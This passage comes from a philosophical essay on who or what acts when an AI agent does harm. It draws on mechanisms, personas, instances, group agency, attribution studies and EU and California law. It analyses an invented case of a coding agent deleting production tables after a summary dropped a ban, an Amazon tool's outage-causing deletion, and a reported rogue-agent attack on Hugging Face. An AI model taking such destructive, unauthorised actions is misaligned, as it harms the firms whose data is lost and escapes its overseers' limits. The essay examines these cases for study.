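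Krickel explains why those two conditions are not enough. Tiredness makes people sleep and sleep makes them less tired, but neither is a component of the other. Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa use the term "coupling-constitution fallacy" for the mistake of inferring that one thing partly makes up another because the two are causally connected. For example, the metal strip in a thermostat expands because of the air in the room, but the air is not part of the expansion.

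Condition (i) blocks the fallacy by requiring that a component lie within the whole's behaviour. But applying it requires already having decided what the whole is. Baumgartner and Casini find the same problem with a bicycle's bottom bracket, which holds the axle between the pedals. Pedalling doesn't change the bracket, yet Craver and colleagues want to count the bracket as a component of cycling. If it counts because cycling depends on it, then gravity, oxygen and moderate temperatures count too. The obvious way to exclude these is to admit only parts of the bicycle, but that presupposes a boundary around the bicycle.

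Kaiser, in *The Components and Boundaries of Mechanisms*, considers other ways to find a mechanism's boundary. Physical boundaries are a poor guide, since the mechanism of muscle contraction includes molecules outside the muscle fibre's membrane. A harness may also run across several machines. Herbert Simon suggested looking for places where interactions become weaker or less frequent, but someone then has to choose a threshold. Frequency may also be a poor guide for agents, since an agent may well exchange more text with a search engine than with its own long-term memory.

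Kaiser offers the best answer to the worry about the internet, on behalf of realists about mechanisms, which is that specifying the phenomenon precisely enough also fixes the boundary of its mechanism. The mechanism by which the summary lost the ban includes the transcript, the compaction routine and the model that wrote the summary, but not the database server. The mechanism that deleted the production database includes the server as well. Neither includes the internet, because almost nothing on the internet affected either outcome. If the agent had copied its command from a web page, the page would be a cause of the deletion, but it would still fail condition (iii), since reading a page does not normally change it. Kaiser notes that other philosophers, such as William Bechtel, think researchers impose these boundaries for their own purposes. But on both views, we have to specify the behaviour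 before asking what is inside the boundary.

*How to determine the boundaries of the mind* proposes a statistical criterion, the Markov blanket. A set of variables has a blanket of other variables that screens it off from the rest, so once we know the values in the blanket, variables further away give us no more information about what is inside. For the model, the context does most of the screening. Given the context c, the reply depends only on the weights and the sampler. The agent system has a wider blanket, roughly the incoming messages and tool results and the outgoing messages and commands. The paper concludes that the boundary of the mind is nested and sometimes extends into the environment. Agents have nested boundaries too, and we cannot determine from the statistics alone which of them encloses the thing that acted.

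Even if everyone agreed on the system's boundary, that would not show which part of it makes the decision. By Craver's test, people's arms are components of copying a pattern of coloured blocks, and their legs are components of finding the way to a museum, but nobody concludes that arms remember or legs plan. Krickel calls this the challenge of trivial extendedness, and proposes counting only components that are "behavior unspecific" as cognitive, roughly those not tied to a particular kind of behaviour. On that proposal, a tool that only drops database tables would not count as cognitive, just as an arm would not. There is a stronger case for treating the context builder and the memory as part of the agent's thinking, because the agent relies on them in every task.

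### Verbs that fit only the whole

In *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* (2003), the neuroscientist Maxwell Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker object to sentences such as "the brain decides" and "the brain believes". They call the error the mereological fallacy, after mereology, the study of parts and wholes. In their view, only a whole human being or animal decides or believes, and saying that a brain does so is senseless rather than false, because we apply such words based on behaviour. People show what they have decided by what they say and do, and a brain has no behaviour of that sort.

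The parallel objection is that "the model decided to delete the database" credits a part with what only the agent system can do. This is fair for "delete", since a network cannot change the world without tools. It is less convincing for "decided". Bennett and Hacker take their standard from Ludwig Wittgenstein, who applied such words only to human beings and to what behaves like them, and it's unclear that an agent system meets this standard any better than a model does. Unlike a brain inside a skull, a model also has some behaviour to judge, because anyone can exchange text with it through a minimal harness.

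Dennett (2007), in *Philosophy as Naive Anthropology*, answered that he had separated personal and subpersonal explanation in 1969. "I pulled my hand away because it hurt" is a personal explanation because it describes what a person felt and did. An account of the nerve signals that moved the arm is subpersonal, and pain does not appear in it. Dennett agreed with Bennett and Hacker that confusing the two is a mistake.

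But Dennett denies that applying psychological words to parts is always nonsense. Scientists who do this attribute a reduced kind of belief or decision, without many of the usual implications. A small child can "sort of" believe that her father is a doctor while knowing little about what doctors do. Describing a part this way is worthwhile if it helps researchers predict and explain, and no rule of language can settle in advance whether it will.

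By that standard, "the model chose the destructive command" is acceptable if it helps predict what the same network will do in other contexts. "The context builder forgot the ban" may be acceptable too, though if the routine only cuts the oldest turns, reading its code gives better predictions. It is a mistake to move from the reduced sense of such words to the full one, and to blame a network that "sort of" chose as if it had known better.

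Dennett's distinction leaves open what in an agent, if anything, corresponds to a person. One reason to pick the agent system is that its goal of cleaning up the tables lasted for hours, longer than any single reply. But the goal lasted as text, which the network had to reread for each reply.

### The Chinese Room

John Searle's Chinese Room, published in 1980, is an argument about whether a whole can have an ability that its parts lack. An English speaker sits in a closed room and receives questions in Chinese. The person uses an English rulebook to choose which symbols to send back, and readers outside think a native speaker wrote them. Because the person understands no Chinese, Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding.

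According to the systems reply, the person is only one part of the system, and the whole system, including the rulebook and the scratch paper, does understand Chinese. Searle replied by supposing that the person memorises the rulebook, does all the work mentally and leaves the room. The system then contains nothing outside the person, who still doesn't understand Chinese. Some critics answered that the person now contains a second system that does. Jack Copeland pointed out that Searle assumes no part of a person can do something the person cannot. That isn't true in general, since a hand can fit through a letterbox and a person cannot.

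If an AI agent is compared to Searle's Chinese room, the model's weights are closer to the rulebook than to the person, who corresponds to the chip. Searle's argument is about understanding, but a database can be deleted whether or not anything understood the command. The systems reply, that the whole room understands Chinese even if the person doesn't, is stronger when applied to action. Searle answered that the person could memorise the whole system and still not understand Chinese. But someone who memorised the harness's code and the password would still need a terminal to delete anything. This supports the claim that the deletion required the whole system, but not that the system understood or intended it.

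### Memory, recovery and stopping

Developers can train models to do work that harnesses used to do, which is a real counterpart to Searle's step of moving the room into the person's head. This matters for an argument from control theory, the engineering study of systems that use feedback to correct themselves. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that adaptation, error recovery and coherence over long tasks are properties of the harness. The network receives only the context that the harness builds, so it can correct an error only if the harness feeds the result back. They therefore call the model "open-loop" and describe the harness as the controller that closes the loop.

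They define three quantities that govern reliability over many steps:

- stability, which holds if the expected distance to the goal never grows from one step to the next, or E[V(s′) | s] ≤ V(s), where V(s) is the distance between the state s and the states consistent with the goal;
- context drift, which is how far the text in the context has moved, statistically, from where it started;
- control lag, which is the number of steps between the harness detecting an anomaly and a correction reaching the model.

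Zhang and colleagues hold that none of these is a property of the model. A better model may make fewer mistakes, but the response to a mistake depends on the harness.

Their own definition of stability counts against this. Written out for one turn, the expected distance is

E[V(s′) | s] = Σ_a π_θ(a | c_H(s)) × E[V(s′) | s, a]

and the model's distribution π_θ is part of the formula. Suppose that each reply takes the agent one step closer to the goal with probability p, and otherwise one step further away. Suppose also that the harness catches and undoes a share q of the bad steps. The expected change in distance per turn is (1 − p)(1 − q) − p, so the run is stable if

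p ≥ (1 − q) / (2 − q)

The model must be right at least half the time if the harness catches no bad steps, but only a third of the time if the harness catches half of them. A better harness can make up for a worse model, and vice versa, so stability is a property of the loop as a whole.

Context drift also depends on both the model and the harness. A wordy model fills the context sooner, and in Chen's experiment the model that wrote the summary strongly affected whether a rule was kept. Drift is also a doubtful measure of trouble, because the context changes whenever the agent gathers useful information and may hardly change when a summary omits one crucial line. Control lag is the best candidate for a property of the harness alone, because it starts only when the harness detects an anomaly. But a model that detects a strange result itself can respond without the harness's signal.

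Calling the harness the controller also makes the argument look stronger than it is. In an autopilot, the controller is the part that chooses the rudder angle. In an agent, the model chooses the next move, so one could just as well call the model the controller and the harness its sensors and motors. Zhang and colleagues found that changing the harness affected coding scores more than switching among three similar models, but their experiments concern performance and do not settle this question.

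Models that manage their own context are a harder case. Even in an ordinary loop, the model usually ends it by sending a reply without a tool call. The model often writes the summaries too, and some products give it tools for saving notes and clearing old results. If developers train a model to use these tools well, the quality of the agent's memory will depend largely on the model's weights.

Zhang and colleagues answer that harnesses have become more complex as models have improved. Claude Code's developers, for example, redesigned parts of its harness instead of removing them. This shows that harnesses still matter, but not that they always will. A model with fixed weights cannot take over storage and execution. A note survives until the next reply only because something outside the network saves it. Something outside the model must also enforce any limit that has to hold when the model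 ignores instructions. If models could update their own weights while they worked, some of the memory would move inside them.

### Context the model cannot see

*AI safety is not a model property*, by Narayanan and Kapoor, relies on facts that a harness cannot put into the context because it has no access to them. Their main example is a phishing email, which tricks its reader into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email may be an ordinary message about an urgent deadline. The page behind the link makes it malicious, and the person who asks for the email does not have to show the model that page. The only way to make a model refuse all phishing emails is to make it refuse to write emails at all.

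If a marketer and a fraudster produce the same context c, the network computes the same distribution π_θ(· | c) for both. If it refuses 30% of such requests, it refuses 30% of the marketers and 30% of the fraudsters, and no further training can separate them. An email scanner that checks the link has the information the model lacks. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want the main defences against misuse placed outside the model. They make similar points about biology, where most of a would-be terrorist's questions would concern ordinary lab work, and about disinformation, where a propagandist can ask for accurate news summaries and add the misleading context separately.

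The essay is mainly about misuse, and Narayanan and Kapoor think its argument applies less strongly to many other failures. They also allow exceptions for content that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children. They originally also listed intimate images made without consent, but removed them after a reader pointed out that the model lacks information about whether the person consented.

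The argument is weaker for the database deletion, which is an accident. Nobody was hiding the ban from the model, and a better summary would have included it. An agent with a browser could also inspect a suspicious link before writing the email. So what a model can see depends partly on its harness, although a careful adversary can still split a harmful job into innocent-looking pieces.

Even where the argument succeeds, safety may still belong to the model rather than the system. Jennifer McKitrick has argued, against views like Lewis's, that some dispositions are extrinsic, meaning that they depend partly on a thing's surroundings. A key can open a certain door until someone changes the lock. A town becomes vulnerable when the army protecting it leaves, even if nothing inside the town has changed. The vulnerability depends on the army but is still a property of the town. Similarly, a model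 can be dangerous at a firm that gives it a production password and harmless at one that does not.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument does rule out calling a model safe without naming a context. Engineers in the downstream tradition that McDermid and colleagues describe already name one when they assess a self-driving car for particular road layouts, speed limits and weather. For an agent, the context would include its passwords and permissions. If a firm takes away a model's access to its database, the model may still tend to write destructive commands, but it no longer endangers that database.

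## The view that a character, a running instance or a group of instances acts

Some people think the actor is neither the model nor the agent system. A developer who works with an agent all day seems to be dealing with a particular individual, who has a personality, remembers the morning's instructions and may have colleagues. That impression suggests three other candidates for what deleted the database: the character the model produces, the single run the developer was talking to, and the group that run belonged to.

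### The actor as a character

In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) proposed that a chatbot plays a part. A pretrained network continues a text in a way that its training data make likely. If the text opens with a brief description of a helpful assistant, the network is likely to write what such an assistant would write. The part can drift because the conversation keeps adding to that description.

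Shanahan and colleagues argue that a language model never settles on a single character, unlike a stage actor, who knows in advance who the character is. The model instead keeps a distribution over characters that narrows as the conversation goes on. Suppose a chatbot plays twenty questions and finally names an object. If the user regenerates that last answer, the chatbot may name a different object that fits all its earlier answers equally well. They conclude from this that the chatbot had never settled on an object.

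They call the network, with its sampler and interface, a simulator, and hold that it has no goals or agency of its own. They say it is "role-play all the way down", meaning that only the characters seem to have goals and agency, and that there is no true self behind them.

On this account, regenerating a chatbot's false answer many times helps show which part it is playing. If it is just making things up, the answers will vary widely. If it is playing an honest character with outdated information, it will keep repeating the same falsehood. A deceptive character also gives steady answers, but they depend on what the listener knows, as when a car dealer lies about a car's age only to buyers who don't know it.

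Role play is less useful for deciding who performed an act. An actor who plays a murderer on stage kills nobody, but an agent that plays a careless administrator and holds a real password does delete the database tables. Shanahan and colleagues similarly note that a user tricked into sending money would take little comfort in learning that the agent was only playing a role. The character can still help explain why the model wrote one command rather than another.

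Their paper is about networks before any fine-tuning, and they warn that further training may blur the line between simulator and character. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) extend the idea to today's agents, which have had a great deal of such training. They propose that pretraining teaches a network to simulate many characters, or personas, and that later training mostly refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. When developers train the network to give reply y to input x, the Assistant becomes more like a character who would say y in response to x.

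This explains some otherwise strange results. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, describe an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned a model to answer a coding question with a command that forcibly deletes all the files in a folder. When the model was then asked whom it would invite to dinner, it named Hitler. We would expect that answer from a malicious character, but not from a mere habit of deleting files. Models trained to write insecure code can also become broadly malicious, but Marks and colleagues point out that this does not happen if the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code. The code is the same in both cases, but writing it on request is not evidence of a bad character.

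Some evidence also comes from inside the models. Beckmann and Butlin report a study in which Lu and colleagues had three open models play 275 roles and averaged each model's activations for each role. The roles differed most along a direction that ran from teachers and librarians to ghosts and demons. In one long conversation about a model's own experience, its activations drifted away from the librarian end, and its replies began to include claims that it was conscious. When the researchers stopped the activations from drifting past a threshold, the claims disappeared.

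### Whether anything stands behind the character

If the Assistant's traits explained everything an agent does, there would be a good case for calling the Assistant the actor. Marks and colleagues leave open whether they do, and describe several possibilities. On the "shoggoth" view, named after a fictional monster, the network has alien goals of its own and plays the Assistant to serve them. On the "operating system" view, the network is a neutral engine and all the goals belong to the characters it runs. An intermediate possibility is that the network has a "router", a simple mechanism that picks which persona to use. Training a product to hold people's attention might produce a router that searches for whichever persona keeps a given user talking, even though no persona has that aim. A network might also simulate a whole story in which a helpful assistant goes bad, in which case the corruption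 would come from the plot rather than from any plan of the Assistant's.

In one of their experiments, the user's message offers two tasks and says a coin flip will decide between them. The text breaks off just before the result, so the network has to continue the user's words, not the Assistant's. When heads meant a task Claude Sonnet 4.5 likes and tails meant one it dislikes, the model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many variants, the pretrained network it was built from typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability. The Assistant's preferences had apparently influenced how the model continued the user's words. This counts against the strictest operating-system view, on which the trained network still only predicts what each speaker would say.

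But a leaked preference falls far short of a hidden agenda. When Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a poem without the usual chat formatting, it continued the text as if it were part of a programming notebook file, much as a pretrained network would. One might expect a shoggoth with its own goals to pursue them without the chat formatting too. Marks and colleagues don't think such observations settle the matter, and they expect longer reinforcement learning to give goals outside any persona more room to develop. Networks that learned chess and Go from scratch became goal-directed without any personas to draw on.

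The answer also affects whether the character exists as a separate agent. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, argue that a character has a mind if attributing beliefs and desires to it is part of the most efficient way to predict what happens. They give the example of two friends playing Dungeons and Dragons, one as a queen and the other as a bard. An observer can predict the game at least as well by attributing minds to the players as by attributing minds to the queen and the bard. The players' minds also explain what happens when someone steps out of character, so attributing minds to the characters is redundant.

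Keeling and Street think a chatbot's character is different from the queen because the network has no coherent psychology that could take the player's place. They rely partly on evidence like the notebook continuation. If the shoggoth view were right, the Assistant would be like the queen, and the network would be the better candidate for what acts. Their account also fits conversations better than it fits agents. They locate the character in an exchange where the user and the model keep modelling each other, but an agent may work for three hours after a single instruction.

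### The actor as one conversation

The same character can be at work in thousands of products at once, but only one firm lost its database. This is a reason to look for an actor that belongs to a single conversation. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers asks what a person is talking to in such a conversation. According to Beckmann and Butlin, he is looking for a single system that actually processes the inputs and produces the replies, lasts through the conversation, and has coherent apparent beliefs and desires that match the ones we attribute to it. Some candidates meet these criteria better than others.

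| Candidate | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Model: the function that the weights define | The same in every conversation | It is abstract, does not change as a conversation proceeds, and behaves very differently in different contexts |
| Physical instance: hardware running the model | A concrete thing that computes replies | One conversation may use many machines, and one machine serves many conversations |
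| Virtual instance: the model as it runs in one conversation, on whatever hardware | Survives a change of machine | If the product switches models midway, one conversation has several interlocutors |
| Thread: a chain of instances, each of which takes over the conversation from the last | Survives a change of machine or model | It may have no hardware and no weights in common from start to finish |
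| Persona: the character | More coherent beliefs and values | One conversation may contain several |

Chalmers favours the thread. "Instance" in the earlier sections meant roughly what Chalmers calls a virtual instance.

A change of machine is the easier case. As a network reads a text, it stores numbers for each token and uses them to process later ones. In Llama 3 70B, a fairly small model by today's standards, the prediction at the 101st token uses 64,000 links to earlier tokens (8 attention heads in each of 80 layers, times 100 earlier positions). Some of the information these links carry resembles a plan. When Claude had to write a line that rhymed with "grab it", a representation of "rabbit" became active before the line began and influenced the words leading up to the rhyme.

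If the next step of the conversation goes to another data centre, the new machine usually rebuilds these stored numbers by running the whole transcript through its own copy of the weights, and gets almost exactly the same values. Beckmann and Butlin say one could count this as a single interrupted instance or as a series of instances with the same history. The choice hardly matters for attribution, because the weights and the context are the same either way.

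Jonathan Birch draws a more sceptical conclusion, which Keeling and Street quote at length. He argues that the lasting conversational partner is an illusion, because ten steps of a conversation might run in ten data centres with only the written record to connect them. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the stored numbers connect one token to the next far more richly than a transcript could. This is convincing within a single response. When a conversation moves between machines, the transcript is the connection, as Birch says, but a machine with identical weights can use it to restore nearly everything else.

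That stops being true when the product switches to a different model, which cannot use the first model's stored numbers and has to build its own from the text. If the switch came after the words "His hunger", the new model might never plan for "rabbit" and might end the line with "habit". Beckmann and Butlin conclude that the conversation then contains two minds in succession, while Chalmers still counts one thread. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, imagines two models that take turns token by token. Congdon expects that the reply would still make sense, and infers that any real unit is as small as one token, produced by its context and the weights used for it. Even if this is right about minds, the unit is too small for attributing actions, because an action such as deleting a database takes more than one token.

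It is harder to say whether a thread survives compaction than whether it survives either kind of switch. In the definition Congdon quotes, an instance succeeds another if it receives the other's conversational history as its context. In the invented case, the context after compaction held only a summary. On a strict reading, the thread ended at compaction, so the thread that dropped the production database is not the one the developer had told to leave it alone. "The agent disobeyed" would then be false, because that agent never received the order. On a looser reading, a thread can forget things, as people do, and the deletion was a lapse of memory. Engineers would fix the summary the same way on either reading, but the agent can be called disobedient only on the looser one.

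In a small experiment, Beckmann and Butlin took a conversation in which the model Qwen 3 32B had come to describe itself as conscious. They kept the text the same and altered only the stored numbers for the model's own earlier turns. Asked ten times who it was, the unaltered model always called itself a "ghost in the machine", while the altered one always called itself a language model. So the character persisted at least partly through the running state of that instance. In ordinary use, though, the weights and the text determine that state, so it is a step in how they produce the next reply rather than a separate cause.

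### The actor as a group

Many products now run several instances together, with one planning, others writing code and another checking it. Christian List and Philip Pettit's *Group Agency* (2011) is the standard account of when a group is itself an agent. They ask the same of a group as of anything else:

- it has states that represent how things are;
- it has states that specify how things should be;
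- it can act on these when the world fails to match what it is aiming for.

These demands are modest enough that, in their illustration, a small robot that finds fallen cylinders on a table and stands them upright meets them. The difficulty for a group is keeping its judgements consistent, which voting does not guarantee. Their best-known example is a court of three judges who must find a defendant liable if and only if a contract forbade an act and the defendant did it.

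| | The contract forbade it | The defendant did it | The defendant is liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge B | Yes | No | No |
| Judge C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's answers are inconsistent even though each judge's answers are consistent. In 2002 List and Pettit proved that no voting procedure always gives complete and consistent results if it accepts any consistent set of opinions, counts all members equally and treats every question in the same way. A court can avoid the inconsistency by voting only on the first two questions and deducing the answer to the third. It then finds the defendant liable although two of its three judges disagree. List and Pettit argue that in such cases the group has a judgement of its own that one cannot work out from its members' views on that question.

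Agents could end up in the same position. Suppose a harness deletes a customer table if the table is a duplicate, nobody uses it and a backup exists. Three instances vote on each condition, and the majority decides. If each instance doubts a different condition, every condition passes by two votes to one and the harness deletes the table, although all three instances would have kept it. It is then more accurate to say that the group deleted the table than that any one instance did. But the rule that combined the votes is part of the harness, so a group like this is hard to distinguish from an agent system that contains three instances.

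Looser groups of instances have a weaker claim to be agents. Instances that leave notes for one another can build up a shared record of what is true and pursue a common goal, which partly meets List and Pettit's first two conditions. But they may have no procedure for reconciling conflicting notes or for acting on the result as a group. If one lead instance makes every decision and the rest carry them out, the group's judgement is just the leader's, and the group is redundant in the same way as the queen and the bard.

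Eryk Salvaggio raises a more basic objection to treating the agents as separate parties. Salvaggio's essay *Models Don't Go Rogue* (Cybernetic Forests) describes the 1,200 agents that exchanged messages before the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face as "one model, run 1,200 times". News of the messages had made the agents sound like 1,200 independent parties. Running one model many times may give more chances to catch a mistake, or every run may make the same mistake.

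A little probability shows when each happens. Let e(c) be the chance that one run gets task c wrong. Runs that receive the same context draw their replies separately, so bad luck in sampling tends to cancel out. But e(c) is the same for all of them, because they share the weights. Over many tasks, with an average error rate of ē, the correlation between two runs' errors is

ρ = Var(e) / (ē(1 − ē))

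If a model has a 10% chance of error on every task and its runs err independently, the correlation ρ between their errors is zero, and a majority vote among 1,200 runs will almost never be wrong. If the model instead always fails on the same tenth of tasks, ρ is one and the vote is wrong as often as a single run. For values of ρ between these, averaging the answers of n runs is about as accurate as averaging n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, so with a correlation of 0.1, 1,200 runs are equivalent to about ten. Voting can also make the result worse. On a task where each run is wrong 60% of the time, a majority of 101 independent runs is right only about 2% of the time, compared with 40% for a single run.

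So a second instance of the same model is often a poor check on the first, particularly if it reads the same context. But the calculation assumes identical contexts, and instances in a group usually have different ones. An instance with the access logs can have evidence that people still use a table, while an instance without them does not. An instance instructed to look for faults may object to a plan that it would have written in another role. Beckmann and Butlin describe two conversations with the same persona in which users supply conflicting news, so one instance comes to believe what the other denies. The three instances that voted on the customer table could likewise disagree despite having the same weights, if each had read different files.

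The objection therefore limits how much independent judgement a group contains, but doesn't rule out that the group acts. It is also a reason for caution when many instances do the same thing. They may have coordinated, or they may have arrived at the same idea separately because they have the same weights and task. Cutting only the channel between them would help distinguish these explanations. If the behaviour continued, communication was not needed to produce it. If it stopped, communication made a difference, but that alone would not show that the group acted, since rumours also spread through crowds by communication and few crowds meet List and Pettit's conditions.

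## The view that builders and deployers act

Models, agent systems, characters and groups of instances are all software. People chose how to train the model, what the harness should keep in a summary, which passwords to hand over and whether anyone would watch the run. Some critics therefore think "the model did it" and "the system did it" both leave out the people who really acted.

Eryk Salvaggio argues for this view in Cybernetic Forests' *The System From Nowhere*. The title refers to a way of talking about AI that omits its human designers and treats it as a force that arose by itself. Salvaggio's examples are headlines about the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, such as the Washington Post's "OpenAI's models went rogue and hacked another company". These headlines leave out decisions that people at OpenAI had made, such as running the test without the model's cybersecurity safeguards.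 Salvaggio blames the omission on where observers draw the system's boundary. The attack looks like a machine's escape if the system includes only the software, but like incompetence if it also includes the people who built and ran it.

The wider boundary is reasonable for some questions. Over a single afternoon, the permission to run destructive commands passed Craver's test in only one direction, but over several months it may pass in both. A firm may grant more permissions to an agent that works well, and will probably take some away after losing a database. If the behaviour in question is how a firm handles its customers' data over a year, the managers who set the permissions are part of the mechanism.

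Salvaggio's argument applies to the harness as much as to the model. In the invented case of the deleted customer tables, the model's developer may have rewarded finishing tasks over asking questions. The harness's vendor chose a compaction routine that dropped a prohibition, and the firm left a production password where the agent would read it. Any of them could have prevented the deletion and can help prevent the next one. The weights and the harness will not change until someone changes them, which is a good reason to begin, as Salvaggio proposes, by asking which human decisions led the model to behave as it did.

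### What a human decision explains

In a follow-up essay for Cybernetic Forests, Salvaggio concedes that nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face. He compares such systems to a pinball machine for words, whose engineers ought to know how its levers interact. But a pinball machine's design only explains why a ball can drop into a certain hole, not why this ball did when the last fifty did not. Likewise, if a thousand firms give the same agent a production password and one of them loses its database, handing over the password explains why the loss was possible, but not why it happened to that firm.

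Huang (2026) argues in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* that people authorise tasks, agents choose the individual operations, and the harm appears in the outcome. In one of Huang's cases, Amazon had set its engineers a target of using its AI coding tool for at least 80% of their weekly work. Weeks later the tool deleted and recreated a cloud environment, causing a 13-hour outage. The target may have made such an accident more likely, but nobody had authorised the tool to judge that deleting the environment was the right fix. Approving each operation doesn't solve this problem either. Huang points out that a log might show 47 approvals from a user but not where the approved steps were leading.

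People can be part of the explanation for a particular act, but only through decisions specific enough to account for it. If the harness's vendor told the summarising model to list only finished and unfinished tasks, that instruction largely explains why the ban disappeared, even if the vendor never thought about databases. A manager's decision to buy a coding agent explains very little about why it disappeared.

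Being responsible for an outcome requires less than acting does. A landlord who leaves a staircase unlit may be responsible for a tenant's fall without having influenced which tenant fell or when.

### How people assign causes

Courts often rely on common sense to decide what caused an injury, so it matters how people without legal training judge cases like these. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, recruited 689 people in the UK and the US for five online studies. Each participant read one story. In most versions, a widely used AI hacked hundreds of accounts at the fictional Zonda National Bank after an exchange with a user named Henry Brown. Participants rated each party from 0 to 100 for how much it caused the losses, how much blame it deserved and how well it could have foreseen the outcome. They also rated how likely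 the losses would have been without each party's contribution.

In the basic version, Brown asked the AI only to "generate money quickly", and the AI chose to hack the bank. The 50 participants in the first study rated the AI 80 for causality on average and Brown 42. For blame, the averages were 78 and 45. Later studies varied who chose the goal and the means, added the developer, or split the AI into two parts. These were their average causality ratings:

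| Version of the story | Brown | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown orders the hack | 82 | 62 | not mentioned |
| Brown asks for money, AI chooses to hack | 51 | 80 | not mentioned |
| AI chooses both the goal and the means | 48 | 78 | not mentioned |
| Brown orders the hack, developer knew of the risk | 86 | 54 | 78 |
| Brown asks for money, developer tested too little | 38 | 73 | 82 |
| Brown orders the hack, AI split in two | 89 | language model 52, agentic tool 57 | not mentioned |
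| Brown asks for money, AI split in two | 25 | language model 69, agentic tool 78 | not mentioned |

Participants thus rated the AI as more causal when it chose the means, but no more so when it also chose the goal. They gave humans in the same position higher causality ratings. When the researchers swapped the roles, so that an AI asked for money and Brown decided to hack the bank, Brown scored 93 for causality, compared with 80 for an AI that had made the same decision.

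Mentioning a developer who hadn't tested the system enough lowered Brown's causality rating from 51 to 38. The AI's rating fell from 80 to 73, but that change was not statistically significant. The new story also said that Brown had gone grocery shopping and left the AI unsupervised. That should have made Brown look worse, so the developer's effect on Brown's rating may be larger than the 13-point drop. But when Brown ordered the hack, mentioning the developer did not lower Brown's rating.

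The last study described the AI as a language model that planned the steps and an "agentic tool" that had the necessary access and carried them out. When Brown asked only for money, participants rated the tool as significantly more causal and more blameworthy than the language model. Carro and Lagnado suggest this is because the tool was closer to the losses. When Brown ordered the hack, the difference was not significant.

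Carro and Lagnado's results don't show that people blame harnesses more than models, because the tool in their story "autonomously" retrieved credentials and made the transfers, whereas an ordinary harness runs the commands that the model writes. They also report that splitting the AI into a language model and a tool lowered its causality rating from 80 to 69, but 69 is the rating for the language model alone. The tool was rated 78, almost the same as the undivided AI. The split had a clearer effect on Brown, whose rating fell from 51 to 25, even though participants could have rated everyone highly.

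Carro and Lagnado present these studies as descriptive, and the studies measure how people attribute harm, not which attribution is correct. The causality ratings may not reflect how much participants thought each party affected the outcome. When Brown ordered the hack and the developer had known of the risk, Brown received the highest causality rating, 86. Yet participants thought the losses would have been less likely without the AI (24) than without Brown (59). Participants may have used "cause" partly to mean "did something wrong".

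### How EU law divides the duties

Legislators don't have to pick one actor, because they can give each party its own duties. The EU AI Act treats a model as an essential component of an AI system but not as a system in itself. A model becomes a system when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. The Act has no separate category for agents. According to the European Commission, an agent typically contains a general-purpose model and is also an AI system, so the rules for general-purpose models and the rules for AI systems both apply.

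The EU AI Act defines a provider as a person or organization that develops a model or system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer, in the definition quoted by the German technology association VDE, is a person or organization that uses a system "under its authority", except for personal, non-professional purposes. In the invented case, the model's developer is the provider of the model, the coding agent's vendor is the provider of the system, and the firm is the deployer. A company that makes both the model and the coding agent is the provider of both.

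Providers of general-purpose models have had duties under the EU AI Act since 2 August 2025. These include keeping technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model, according to DLA Piper's *Latest wave of obligations under the EU AI Act take effect* (2025). For models that were already on the market, the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) lists a compliance deadline of 2 August 2027. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. As Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains, it can obtain access to a model for evaluation, require corrective measures, and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

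The heaviest duties for systems apply only to high-risk ones, and in July 2026 the EU postponed them. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives the new dates:

- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in listed areas such as employment, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement;
- 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products such as medical devices.

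The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms both. From then on, providers of such systems must have them assessed for conformity with the Act's requirements. According to the Commission's *Article 26* summary, deployers must follow the provider's instructions, arrange competent human oversight, monitor the system, report incidents and keep logs for at least six months. Cleaning up customer tables doesn't appear to fall in any of the listed areas, so the firm in the invented case would probably have none of these deployer duties even after 2028.

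Companies can also use the line between a model and a system to deflect complaints. When regulators argued that Clearview AI's facial recognition system violated privacy rights, the company answered that its algorithm was a neutral model because it was separate from the database of numerical descriptions of faces. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) discusses the case as an example of unclear definitions. Clearview could keep operating in most of the US but not in the EU, Canada or Australia, though the paper attributes this mainly to differences in privacy law.

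The 2026 amendments make the line between model and system matter less when one company provides both. White & Case reports that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose models, now also supervises certain systems those providers offer.

### Whether a defendant can blame the AI

The AI Act mostly sets duties in advance and leaves compensation to other laws. In the US, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) added *Civil Code section 1714.46*, which bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing in their defense that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The rule took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts.

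The rule is narrow, and defendants can still present evidence about causation, what they could have foreseen and other people's fault. If customers sued the firm that deleted their data, it could argue that the harness's vendor had concealed how often summaries lose instructions, but it could not plead in its defence that the agent had deleted the data on its own. Under the rule, the model may still have selected the command, but the defendant can't use that fact as an excuse.

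### Intent without a mind

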